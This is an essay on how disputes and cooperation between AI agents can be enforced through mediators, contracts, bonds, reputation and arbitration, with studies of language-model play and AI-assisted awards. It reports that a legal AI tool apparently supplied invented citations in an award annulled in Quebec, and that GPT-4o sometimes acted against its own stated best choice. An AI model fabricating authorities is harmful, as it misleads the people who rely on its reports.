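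Such promises can become circular, since each fund's decision depends on the other's. If the funds are run by programs that can read each other's code, one solution is a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this is fragile, because two companies' agents will rarely have identical code. They describe a more robust program that cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's simulated move. Two such programs always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates. With the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma above, a program that always defected against this one would average 1.02, compared with 2 from cooperating.

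*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows that, in any two-player game, conditional commitments can in theory support every pair of payoffs that is feasible and individually rational. A pair is feasible if the players could produce it on average by combining outcomes of the game, and individually rational if neither player gets less than it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. The commitments are voluntary, so each player can still play the original game without one.

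In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. The theorem therefore covers the outcome in which both get 2, but also much more unequal ones. For example, the agents could commit to a coin toss between mutual cooperation and an outcome in which only the seller's agent cooperates. The seller would average 1 and the buyer 2.5. This can also be an equilibrium, so the agents still have to bargain over which commitments to make, and they risk making the incompatible demands that DiGiovanni describes.

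Private information reduces what commitments can achieve. According to *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), players who make conditional commitments after learning their private information can reach only payoffs that also give them a reason to report that information honestly. In the earlier dispute, where only A knows whether its case is strong, A would still have to gain from admitting a weak case, so commitments alone would not eliminate the fights.

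*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* examines a possible remedy, in which players can also set conditions on disclosing their information. For example, A could agree to reveal the server log only to an opponent that has already committed to a settlement based on it. The paper gives examples in which conditional disclosure allows an efficient outcome but unconditional disclosure does not.

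*Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) uses an optional mediator to help players in large games reach an equilibrium that they could have reached if everyone's private information had been public. This removes some of the harm from secrecy, but it would not make agents cooperate in a game where they would defect with full information.

### How this differs from deciding a dispute

The mediator takes the actions itself, whereas an arbitrator decides the consequences of actions the parties have already taken, so with a mediator there is no award for a loser to ignore. In the data-cleaning job, the data firm's agent would let the mediator run the cleaning software, and the retailer's agent would let it run the acceptance check. Software can hand over control more easily than people can. But if the data firm still controls the server, it could skip the last 2,000 records after delegating, and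 the two sides would again need somebody to establish what happened.

A contract is closer to arbitration, because somebody must still establish who defected and collect the money. The contract fixes the amount in advance, so an adjudicator only has to decide the facts. This works well for a promise such as "fewer than ten duplicates", but badly when the parties have overlooked something. If the retailer's database contains records in a language the cleaning software can't process, a mediator's plan or a list of payments may not cover the case, but an arbitrator can still judge what would be reasonable.

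The approaches can therefore complement each other. A mediator could handle the routine parts of a job, a contract could set payments for measurable failures, and an arbitrator could decide the rest.

### What language models did with these devices

CoopEval is the first study to compare several of these devices using the same AI agents. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, the pool game with three players, the trust game and a small version of the Traveler's Dilemma. Each model played against every other model and copies of itself, and together they made more than 50,000 decisions. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and replaced the names of the actions with neutral labels, so a model could not respond just to the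 word "cooperate".

For mediation, each agent designed a mediator by listing what the mediator would do for each possible number of agents delegating to it. The agents then voted for all the designs they approved of, and the design with the most votes was used, with ties broken at random. Each agent could still act for itself instead of delegating. Contracts were proposed and chosen the same way, but the winning contract took effect only if every agent signed it.

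The study also tested two mechanisms that rely on the prospect of future interactions. Under repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw what had happened in the previous three rounds. Under reputation, agents met new partners and saw those partners' records. In one version, they also saw how the partners' earlier opponents had behaved.

In the table, 0 is the payoff if all agents defect and 1 is the payoff if all cooperate. The figures for single games are rescaled from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report. The last column shows the results after 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which models that earned more took a growing share of the population. The researchers could not calculate these results for reputation.

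| | Prisoner's dilemma | Pool game | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No device** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, with opponents' records** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| **Reputation, basic** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
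| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a device, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost all the time. With one, the models mostly explained their choices in terms of their own payoffs and what the others were likely to do. This suggests that cooperation didn't depend on the models being generous, which is encouraging for the theory.

Contracts outperform mediation overall almost entirely because of the pool game. In the other three games, the two perform about equally well. The pool game is the only one with three players, so the mediator's veto problem should matter most there. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, and 70% of the three-player groups contained at least one of them, compared with 56% of the pairs. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

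A high total payoff under contracts doesn't show that every agent gained by signing, because contracts move money between agents and one can gain at another's expense. In the pool game with contracts, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each agent gets if all contribute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have kept if nobody had contributed. Claude's figure has an error margin of 0.62, so a few games may account for it, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

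The poor results for reputation are surprising because, in theory, the version with opponents' records can also support full cooperation. Giving the models more information made them cooperate less. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. A marketplace that relies on ratings to keep AI agents honest should test whether its agents use the ratings sensibly.

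Scores near 1 after selection mean that the models that prospered had learned, or already knew, how to cooperate with each other under these rules. GPT-4o would score only 0.25 with mediation in the final population. Selection only changed how common the six existing models were. It did not produce new agents that looked for weaknesses in the rules, and a company might build one.

### Could the models design good rules?

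Most of the mediators the models proposed made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was 80–89% in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and about 22% lower in the Traveler's Dilemma and the pool game. GPT-4o's proposals were likely to fail in both of the latter games, Qwen3-30B's in the Traveler's Dilemma, and GPT-5.2's in the pool game.

One wrong rule can make a mediator fail. A sample prompt in the study shows a mediator for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates even when only one agent delegates to it. The other agent can then get a payoff of 3 by defecting, so nobody should delegate. A company that asked its agent to draft a mediator's rules would need to check what happens to an agent that delegates alone.

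The proposed contracts did even better in some games, making cooperation at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other agents did, in 94% of cases in the pool game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder: Claude's contracts succeeded 83% of the time, but the other models' contracts succeeded only 50–67% of the time.

Voting made up for many of the bad proposals, because the group needed only one good design. In most settings, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70–90% of the time. Agents then signed the winning contract at even higher rates. Once they had signed, cooperating was usually the best choice regardless of what the others did, while agents with a mediator still had to see why delegating was worthwhile. This difference probably explains why the weaker models did better with contracts.

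But contracts were not always easier. Tewolde and colleagues also tested the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is already an equilibrium and each agent only needs to trust that the others will cooperate too. Contracts were the only device that failed to solve this problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, perhaps because they complicated a simple game.

### How far the results carry over

These games are much simpler than commercial disputes. Each agent had two to four actions and saw every payoff before it chose. In the data-cleaning job, the retailer's agent may not know what it costs the data firm to clean a record, and perhaps neither side knows how much damage a duplicate will cause. Agents that don't know the payoffs can't easily tell whether a proposed mediator or contract is good.

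Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models, game and device only three times. They accept that this may be too few to draw conclusions about any single combination, so they rely on the combined results. The data are convincing evidence of the large gap between having no device and having a mediator or a contract, but not of small differences between two models.

The mediator was also perfectly reliable, and every agent knew its plan. Some mistakes would do little harm. Suppose that when only one agent delegates, the mediator wrongly cooperates on its behalf 10% of the time. Against a defector, delegating then gives an agent 0.9 on average, compared with 1 from defecting. Against another delegator, it still gives 2, compared with an average of 1.2 from defecting. Delegating is better as long as the agent thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to delegate. At a 50% error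 rate, defecting would be just as good even against an agent that was certain to delegate.

### Should a third party influence which agents get built?

Owners choose their agents' underlying models, instructions and tools before the agents meet. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that this choice is itself a game and that a third party should try to improve its outcome. They use "mediator" broadly, for anyone who restricts the choices, pays for some of them, recommends a combination or controls what information people receive.

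In one example, two companies choose agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices, which helps it claim a larger share. In equilibrium, both choose cheap models, the second company uses the tool, and each gets 3.90. If both used expensive models without the tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23.

Banning the tool produces a new equilibrium worth 4.62 to the first company and 3.85 to the second. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second company loses 0.05. A platform could impose the ban anyway. If the arrangement had to be voluntary, as arbitration is, the first company would need to pay the second at least 0.05, which its gain of 0.72 would easily cover.

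Madmon and Tennenholtz also apply the idea to data from bargaining games between 13 language models. They treat the average payoffs as a game in which two people, Alice and Bob, each choose a model. In the only equilibrium without intervention, both choose versions of Anthropic's Claude. Limiting the choice to all Google's Gemini models except one older version raises the total payoff by about 11%. Keeping all 13 models available but recommending certain pairs, and giving vouchers to those who comply, raises it by about 30%. The vouchers would cost the platform about a third of that gain.

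These are calculations from recorded games, and nobody has tested whether real companies would respond this way. The result for Gemini also depends on leaving out the older model, because including it creates another equilibrium that is worse than having no restriction. A platform would have to know how every pair of models performs to choose the right restriction, and it would have to repeat the work whenever a new model came out.

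Madmon and Tennenholtz discuss two objections to intervention. The first is that markets correct themselves and intervention discourages innovation. They reply that third parties should intervene only where there is evidence of a problem, and that researchers need better ways to identify such cases. The second is that an intervention can raise the total while making somebody worse off, as the tool ban does. They suggest requiring that nobody loses, or weighing fairness as well as the total.

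They leave open how a mediator should act when it doesn't know the companies' preferences, and how the choice of agents affects what those agents later do. Their proposal also assumes the mediator wants to raise the total payoff. A platform that sells its own models might instead restrict customers to those models to earn more.

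## Why would the losing agent comply with the award?

An arbitrator, unlike a mediator that acts for the agents, leaves the loser free to ignore the decision. A self-interested agent will pay the award only if it would lose at least as much by defying it.

### The compliance condition

An agent that defies an award may forfeit its bond and lose future business. It therefore complies if:

gain from defying ≤ bond lost + *v* × δ/(1 − δ)

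Here *v* is what future dealings are worth to the agent in each period, and δ is its discount factor. The last term is the present value of all later periods.

Suppose the retailer's agent paid 100 in advance for the data cleaning, and the adjudicator decides that the work is worth 60. The data firm's agent must refund 40. If it refuses, it loses the bond of 25 it posted and its place in the market, which is worth 3 a period. With a discount factor of 0.9, that future trade is worth 3 × 0.9/0.1, or 27. Defying the award would save the agent 40 and cost it 52, so it pays.

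If the agent can return to the market under a new identity, it keeps its future trade. It then risks only its bond of 25, so it doesn't pay the award. The table adds two intermediate cases.

| Case | Bond lost | Future trade lost | Total | Does it pay 40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keeps its identity, and everyone learns of the default** | 25 | 27 | 52 | Yes |
| **Keeps its identity, and half of its trading partners learn of the default** | 25 | 13.5 | 38.5 | No |
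| **Returns at once under a new identity** | 25 | 0 | 25 | No |
| **Returns under a new identity, but newcomers earn nothing for eight periods** | 25 | 15.4 | 40.4 | Yes |

The waiting period in the last row deters default because an agent that takes a new identity loses 15.4, but every honest newcomer loses the same amount. Even an agent that keeps its identity pays the award only if it values the future enough, with a discount factor of at least 0.83. An agent whose owner plans to retire it next week has only the bond to lose.

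### Escrow

Putting the 100 in escrow would stop the loser from deciding whether to pay it, but the harm can exceed the amount held. Suppose the data firm's agent deletes part of the database by mistake and causes a loss of 300. The program can return the payment of 100 and hand over the bond of 25, which leaves 175 unpaid as an ordinary debt. Future trade worth 27 is not enough to make the agent pay it.

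A larger deposit would cover more of the harm, but it ties up capital. Raising the deposit from 25 to 40 would make the agent pay the refund even if it could change its identity. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the extra 15 units, returned one period later, at 13.5. If the deposit earns no interest, the increase costs the agent 1.5 a period, half of the 3 it earns from trading.

*The Agent Economy* proposes using a blockchain contract as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court. The contract would release payment when the seller's agent submits a cryptographic proof that it finished the task. This suits a computation whose result a program can verify. For the data-cleaning job, a proof could show that the agreed software ran on all 10,000 records, but somebody would still have to judge whether two similar entries belong to the same customer.

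### Reputation and the merchant judges

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, by Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1990), explains how a judge who cannot seize anything can still get awards paid. It uses the example of the medieval fairs of Champagne in France, where merchants often traded with strangers from distant cities.

In their model, traders meet a new partner in each period and play a prisoner's dilemma. A private judge keeps a register of unpaid judgments:

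1. Before trading, each merchant can pay the judge a fee to find out whether its partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two merchants trade, and each either deals honestly or cheats.
3. A merchant that was cheated can complain, at some cost, but only if it consulted the judge beforehand.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat can refuse, in which case the judge adds the unpaid judgment to the register.

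Merchants have a reason to shun any trader on the register of unpaid judgments. Such a trader loses little by adding another judgment, so a new partner expects it to cheat and won't deal honestly with it. This makes the threat of exclusion credible even though nobody orders the merchants to carry it out.

Honest trade is an equilibrium if the damages are large enough to remove the gain from cheating and make complaining worthwhile, but no larger than the value of the cheat's future trade after consultation fees. Sometimes no amount satisfies both limits. Suppose consulting the judge costs 0.5 a period, which reduces the value of the data firm's future trade from 27 to 22.5. If skipping records saves the firm 30, the damages must be at least 30 to deter it, but without a bond it will refuse to pay more than 22.5. A bond of 25 raises that limit to 47.5, so the firm would pay damages large enough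 to deter it.

Merchants need little information, because they can ask the judge one question about one partner instead of following everyone's history. Only those who consulted the judge can complain, which also gives each merchant a reason to pay for the register instead of relying on others to do so.

Enforcement through reputation needs identities that last. A medieval merchant could not easily change identity, but *The Agent Economy* proposes letting each agent issue its own as soon as it is created. The same proposal relies on permanent records of misbehaviour and lets agents pledge their reputation as collateral. Self-issued identities weaken both measures, because an agent can leave a bad record behind by obtaining a new identity. An agent could prove which model it runs, but this would not identify it, since many owners use the same model.

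The proposal would also keep separate reputations for separate tasks. This gives customers more accurate information, but it weakens the punishment for defaulting. If a default on data cleaning doesn't affect the agent's standing in code review, the agent risks only its data-cleaning business.

Agents must also react sensibly to the register. The language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested cooperated less when given fuller records of their partners' dealings, so a market of such agents may not reproduce what the merchants did.

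### What a court will enforce

The prospect of a court case can also make the loser pay. Suppose the award is 40 and enforcing it in court costs each side 5. If the data firm's agent changes its identity to avoid paying, but the retailer can still find the firm, the firm loses its bond of 25 and may later have to pay 45. The firm does better by paying at once if the chance of having to pay later is above one-third. The retailer would not go to court over an award of 4, because enforcing it would cost more than the award.

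The New York Convention requires courts in its member states to enforce foreign awards unless one of a few exceptions applies. Under Article V, a court may refuse if the loser proves one of the following:

- A party lacked legal capacity, or the arbitration agreement was invalid.
- The loser had no proper notice or could not present its case.
- The award decided matters outside the agreement.
- The tribunal or procedure was not the one the parties had agreed on.
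- The award is not yet binding, or a court in the country of the arbitration has set it aside or suspended it.

The court may also refuse if its own law does not allow arbitration of that kind of dispute or if enforcement would violate public policy. A mistake about the facts or the law is not a ground for refusal, so a court will normally enforce an award even if it thinks the award is wrong.

The exception for tribunals and procedures matters most for AI. According to Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration*, no binding instrument deals directly with arbitrators' use of AI. The article says that this exception and a matching one in the UNCITRAL Model Law, a template for national arbitration statutes, nevertheless support the rule that arbitrators must decide for themselves. Guidelines from several arbitration institutions, including the American Arbitration Association,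 contain the same rule.

### The Quebec annulment

The Quebec Superior Court's ruling in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) appears to be the first in which a state court set aside an AI-drafted award. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* covers the case.

Osman, which provides residential care for adults, claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health body for a period in which it had received no payment. Their agreement gave Osman 90 days to file a notice of disagreement. In November 2021 the health body confirmed that it would not pay, and Osman filed its notice in August 2024. In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim because the notice was late.

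To support his reasoning, Jeanniot cited a legal article, three court decisions and an arbitration award. Nobody could find the article, and the decisions and the award did not exist. The reference numbers he gave for the decisions belonged to unrelated cases. He cited no other legal authorities except when summarizing the parties' arguments.

The court reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision, though it accepted that using AI is not in itself a ground for annulment. Writing the reasons is part of deciding, because judges often discover only while writing that their first impression was wrong. Clerks and research assistants may help, as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the text. Justice Martin Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority and had failed to review the result. On 22 April 2026, Sheehan set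 the award aside and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

The arbitration result may well have been correct. The court rejected a separate argument that the 90-day limit violated public policy, and noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement, so a new arbitrator could dismiss the claim again. The annulment protected the parties' right to a decision by the person they had chosen, and even an accurate AI might not have satisfied that right.

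Jeanniot denies delegating anything. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), he says he drafted the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool for more authorities and did not check them. His account is plausible, but he has an obvious interest in giving it, and it does not address the court's complaint about the lack of review.

Under the ruling, a court could still decide that the breach had not affected the award if the arbitrator used AI only slightly or on a minor issue. The ruling also offers little help in detecting careful delegation. Simson (2026) asks in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* how anyone could identify excessive reliance on AI without an obvious sign such as invented citations. An arbitrator who let a model decide the case and then checked every reference might leave no evidence.

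The law firm Noerr expects German courts would probably reach a comparable result, whether asked to set aside a German award or to enforce a foreign one. *AI = Arbitrators' Intelligence* (Maurer, 2026) still presented the Quebec ruling in August as an example of how a losing party can attack an award.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

The American case is much less informative. In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), John LaPaglia, a customer of the games platform Steam, challenged an award in favour of Steam's owner, Valve, in the US District Court for the Southern District of California. He had sought about $3,267 in damages for inflated prices, plus other relief, and the arbitrator had awarded him nothing. LaPaglia argued, among other things, that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI.

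His evidence that the arbitrator had used AI was weak. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reproduces his motion, which pointed to uncited statements in the award, including an allegedly false one about horror elements in the game Roblox. His lawyers' clerk had also asked ChatGPT whether a person had written the passage, and it said the style suggested AI. But a person can also make an unsupported claim in awkward prose. In the Quebec case, the court could check whether the references were invented.

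On 9 December 2025 the judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether it mattered. She found that the case raised no question of federal law and that LaPaglia had not shown that more than $75,000 was at stake. According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June 2025. The award appears to stand, since the dismissal is the latest entry on Law360's case page, *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025).

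The dismissal suggests that US state courts will hear most domestic disputes over small AI-assisted awards, and those courts may not all rule the same way. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2025), which discusses the earlier ruling the judge relied on, notes that the problem barely affects international awards. US law gives federal courts jurisdiction over New York Convention awards of any amount.

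### An award with no human author

In neither case had the parties knowingly chosen an AI adjudicator. The Quebec court annulled the award because the procedure differed from the one the parties had agreed on. If a contract names a model as the sole arbitrator, a decision by that model follows the agreement, so this objection largely does not apply. Maurer's warning also concerns using AI for tasks relevant to the decision without every party's explicit consent.

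But consent may not be enough. Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath, of the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, told Mealey's International Arbitration Report that France and the United Arab Emirates require a human arbitrator. The Quebec court also worried about public confidence in decisions by an opaque machine, and the consent of two companies would not restore that confidence. No court has settled whether a model's output is an arbitral award at all. If it is not, the New York Convention would not apply. In the same Mealey's feature, Antoine Smiley and Eugenie Rogers of Reed Smith say they think courts should eventually respect clauses that entrust judgements of fairness to AI-assisted decisions.

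A human arbitrator's signature helps protect an award from challenge only if the arbitrator has studied the case. In the American Arbitration Association's system, the parties consent to a draft by the model and a decision by a human arbitrator. If the arbitrator signed the draft without studying the file, the parties would not get the procedure they chose, and the loser could make much the same argument as in Quebec. An openly automated award could be safer from this challenge than one that a human merely signed. The association could reduce the risk by recording which documents the arbitrator opened and what changed between the draft and the award.

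Designers can also make the decision binding by contract instead of calling it an award. Companies sometimes agree that an accountant will fix a price, and they could give a model the same role. If the loser refused to pay the model's figure, the winner would sue for breach of contract. The court would not have to recognise an AI as an arbitrator, but the winner could not rely on the Convention for easy enforcement abroad.

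The loser can profit from challenging an award even if the challenge fails. Suppose a challenge costs the data firm 5 and delays the refund of 40 it owes by two months. With a discount factor of 0.9 a month and no interest on the award, the delay cuts the refund's present value to 32.4, so the firm gains 2.6 after the cost of the challenge. Interest at a realistic rate and an order to pay the winner's legal costs would remove this incentive. In mid-2026, experts told Law360 that AI was leading to more challenges to awards (*3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch*, 2026).

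### Who owes the money when an agent contracts?

The New York Convention covers disputes between natural or legal persons, and software is neither. An enforceable award must therefore name the data firm, not its agent, and the firm can argue that it never agreed to arbitrate.

Bridget McCormack, who runs the American Arbitration Association, and the law professor David Hoffman examine this problem in *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure* (2026). According to Consumer Finance Monitor's summary, they argue that contract law depends on ideas such as assent, notice, authorisation and intent, which are hard to apply when software acts within broad limits set by its owner. They see a possible solution in the law of agency, which governs when one person's acts bind another.

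Under that law, a company is bound if it authorized its representative to make the deal. It can also be bound if its own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the representative had authority. Suppose the data firm tells its agent never to accept arbitration but gives it unrestricted access to the firm's contracting account. The retailer sees only the access, so it has a good argument that the firm is bound.

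A company can also approve a contract afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the data firm learns what its agent signed and keeps the payment of 100, a court could treat that as approval. The firm could not normally keep the money and reject only the arbitration clause. But ratification requires knowledge, and a company whose agents sign thousands of contracts a day may not have read any of them.

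McCormack and Hoffman also consider errors that agents repeat across thousands or millions of transactions, which could produce class actions. A refund of 40 is manageable, but 10,000 identical refunds would cost the data firm 400,000 and might exceed the value of its entire business. The firm would then have less reason to pay any of them. If a program pays out under an award that a court later annuls, and the payment system cannot reverse the transfer, the party that lost the arbitration has to pursue the winner for the money.

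McCormack's association would gain business if companies adopted arbitration for their agents, so she is not a neutral judge of how much they need it. The legal questions are still real. Hoffman notes that courts have usually adapted existing law to new technology one case at a time.

Holding the principal responsible makes compliance more likely, because the company has more to lose than its agent. If the data firm runs ten agents and customers would abandon all of them after a default, the trade at risk rises from 27 to 270. Giving one agent a new identity would no longer avoid the loss. The company could still run each agent through a separate subsidiary with almost no assets, and an award against that subsidiary might be worthless. Customers can protect themselves by requiring a guarantee from the parent company.

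### Disputants with no court above them

Without outside enforcement, an award lasts only while each side prefers obeying it to defying it. States that agree to arbitrate are in this position, because no court can reliably force them to obey. In 1872 an arbitration tribunal ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for damage done by British-built warships during the American Civil War, and Britain paid. In 2016 another tribunal ruled largely for the Philippines in its dispute with China over the South China Sea, and China rejected the award.

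In the earlier dispute over 100 units, A would win a fight with probability 0.7 and fighting would cost each side 10. Any award to A between 60 and 80 is self-enforcing as long as those odds don't change. If A's chance of winning later rises to 0.9, A can expect 80 from a fight and would no longer comply with an award of 65. An adjudicator could prevent this by awarding A 80 at the start, which B would barely accept. If A's chance might rise to 0.95, the award would have to be at least 85, which is more than B would accept today.

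Giving reasons can also make an award harder to sustain. The mediator that Hörner and colleagues describe keeps the peace partly by hiding from a strong party that its opponent is weak. A reasoned award could reveal that weakness and give the strong party a reason to fight. The Quebec court valued written reasons because they help parties understand and trust a decision, but courts can enforce the awards it dealt with. Where no court can enforce an award, an adjudicator may sometimes have to withhold its reasons to get the parties to comply.

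When both sides owe something, the adjudicator can split the exchange into steps. Suppose each must hand over something worth 40, and future good relations are worth 27 to each. Whoever moves second can gain 40 by refusing, which is more than the 27 it would lose. If they exchange in two steps of 20, refusing gains only 20 at each step, so both have reason to continue.

Instalments help less when only one agent owes the other. If the loser values future relations with the winner at 27, it will not pay 40 at once, but it will make ten payments of 4, beginning now. Those payments cost the loser about 26 in present value. They are worth the same to an equally patient winner, so the instalments amount to a smaller award.

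### Bargaining after the award

The parties can renegotiate once they know the result. Suppose the data firm's agent owes 40 but can escape under a new identity and lose only its bond of 25. If the system destroys forfeited bonds, the retailer gets nothing from a default, so the data firm's agent can offer 12 in full settlement and the retailer is better off accepting. If the system pays forfeited bonds to the winner, the retailer won't accept less than 25. Either way, the award of 40 is worth at most 25 to the retailer, and agents that foresee this will use that lower value when they decide whether to enter arbitration.

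The firms can also renegotiate a threat to stop trading. If their future trade is worth 27 to each of them, the retailer loses as much as the data firm by ending it. After a default, both would gain by forgetting the debt and resuming trade, and a data firm that expects this has less reason to pay. The retailer could insist on compensation first, but the data firm would pay no more than 27. The merchant judges' system is less vulnerable to renegotiation because it relies on strangers, who protect themselves by refusing to deal honestly with a defaulter.

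Renegotiation can also benefit both sides. Suppose the data firm could clean the remaining records properly at a cost of 20, and the retailer would value this at 45. Both would prefer the extra work to a refund of 40. An escrow program that pays out the moment the adjudicator decides would leave them no time to agree to this instead. A delay of a day or two, with the funds still locked, would give them time without letting the loser evade the award.

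## Are AI adjudicators accurate and consistent enough?

Escrow, bonds and courts can make a loser pay whether or not the award is right. An AI adjudicator can be inaccurate (its awards don't match the facts and the contract), unrepeatable (it gives different awards when run again on the same file) or biased towards one side. A model that awarded the seller 80 in every dispute would be repeatable, but inaccurate and biased.

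Accuracy matters mainly for the second test of stability, whether an agent gains by making false reports. Suppose 100 units are in escrow for an all-or-nothing job, and the data firm's agent can save 30 by skipping records and claiming to have finished. The adjudicator checks every job and is right with probability *q*, whether the work is good or bad. An honest seller then receives 100*q* on average. A cheating seller receives 100(1 − *q*) on average and keeps the 30 it saved, so honesty earns more when *q* is above 65%. An adjudicator that is right 90% of the time therefore deters this kind of cheating, though its mistakes still cost honest sellers an average of 10 units per job.

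An adjudicator's bias affects the first test, whether both agents enter arbitration. In the original dispute, both prefer arbitration to court if the award averages between 45 and 75. If the adjudicator should award 60 but favours the seller by an average of 10 units, the buyer's agent still signs, but at 20 units it goes to court. High legal costs can therefore make even a fairly biased adjudicator acceptable to both agents.

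Repeatability matters for the third and fourth tests. If another run could reverse the award, the loser has a reason to demand a rerun instead of paying. A party that could rerun the model privately would submit only the result it liked. An inconsistent adjudicator also makes the award harder to predict, which pushes the parties' final offers further apart.

### Disputed markets on Polymarket

The closest thing to field evidence on AI adjudicators comes from betting disputes. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 Polymarket markets in which someone had challenged the proposed result and a final result had followed. The models could search the web but were told to use only information from before the final decision. The study asked each model three times how each market should resolve under Polymarket's rules and took the majority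 answer as the model's decision.

| Model | Agreed with the official result | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V3.1** | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| **Qwen Max** | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| **GPT-4o** | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| **GPT-4o Search Preview** | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The margin of error on the agreement figures is about 4 to 6 points, so the first three models are too close to rank. The search version of GPT-4o gave the same answer when asked again much more often than the ordinary version, but it agreed with the official result less often, so repeatability is weak evidence of accuracy.

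These scores probably overstate the models' accuracy somewhat. The sample includes any market with at least one challenge, but a single challenge doesn't trigger a vote, so some of the 259 markets probably never reached one, and those would have been easier to judge. A model that searches the web may also find the final result despite its instructions. Wen and colleagues also don't report how well a crude rule, such as always answering "No", would have done.

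A contested vote is also a poor measure of the truth. In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June. It drew more than $200 million in trading. Zelenskyy went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, but others disagreed because he wore no tie and the pieces didn't match. Traders proposed and challenged both answers, and UMA's token-holders eventually decided on "No". Traders who had bet on "Yes" complained that the vote was too centralised and the interpretation subjective, while UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied any manipulation.

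A model that answered "Yes" to this question would count as wrong by the study's measure, although no further fact about the jacket could settle the question. Even when questions have right answers, the same rate of agreement with official results is compatible with a wide range of accuracy. Suppose the official result is right in 90% of disputed yes-or-no markets and a model agrees with it in 90%. The model could be right every time, if it disagrees only with wrong results, or just 80% of the time, if it disagrees only with correct ones.

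The agreement rate is more useful for predicting whether an award would survive an appeal to the same voters. At 90% agreement, a loser who appeals can expect to win about 10% of the time, so an appeal that costs 10 units and could recover 40, as in the earlier example, isn't worth filing. With the weakest model in the table, the loser would win 29% of the time, and the average recovery of 11.4 units would exceed the cost.

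Wen and colleagues also asked four models to predict from a market's rules alone whether anybody would dispute it. Half of the 1,098 markets had been disputed, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 40% and 57%, so a company can't rely on models like these to pick out the contracts that will end in arbitration. Wen and colleagues infer that disputes arise mostly from later events, such as conflicting news reports, rather than from unclear wording. The suit market involved both, since "suit" was vague from the start but caused trouble only because of what Zelenskyy later wore.

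Accuracy also depends heavily on the subject. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites a language-model oracle from Chainlink Labs that was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84–85% of questions about politics and cryptocurrency. It reports that UMA's own bot is about 90% accurate and costs half a cent per question. In the data-cleaning dispute, counting duplicates is a factual check, like looking up a sports score, but pricing a partly finished job takes judgement.

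### Comparisons with human judges

Most comparisons with professionals involve judges rather than arbitrators. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an appeal in a war crimes case. Different versions of the case varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Posner and Saran found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students had behaved the same way, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges.

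Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. According to their summary of the work, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), the model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

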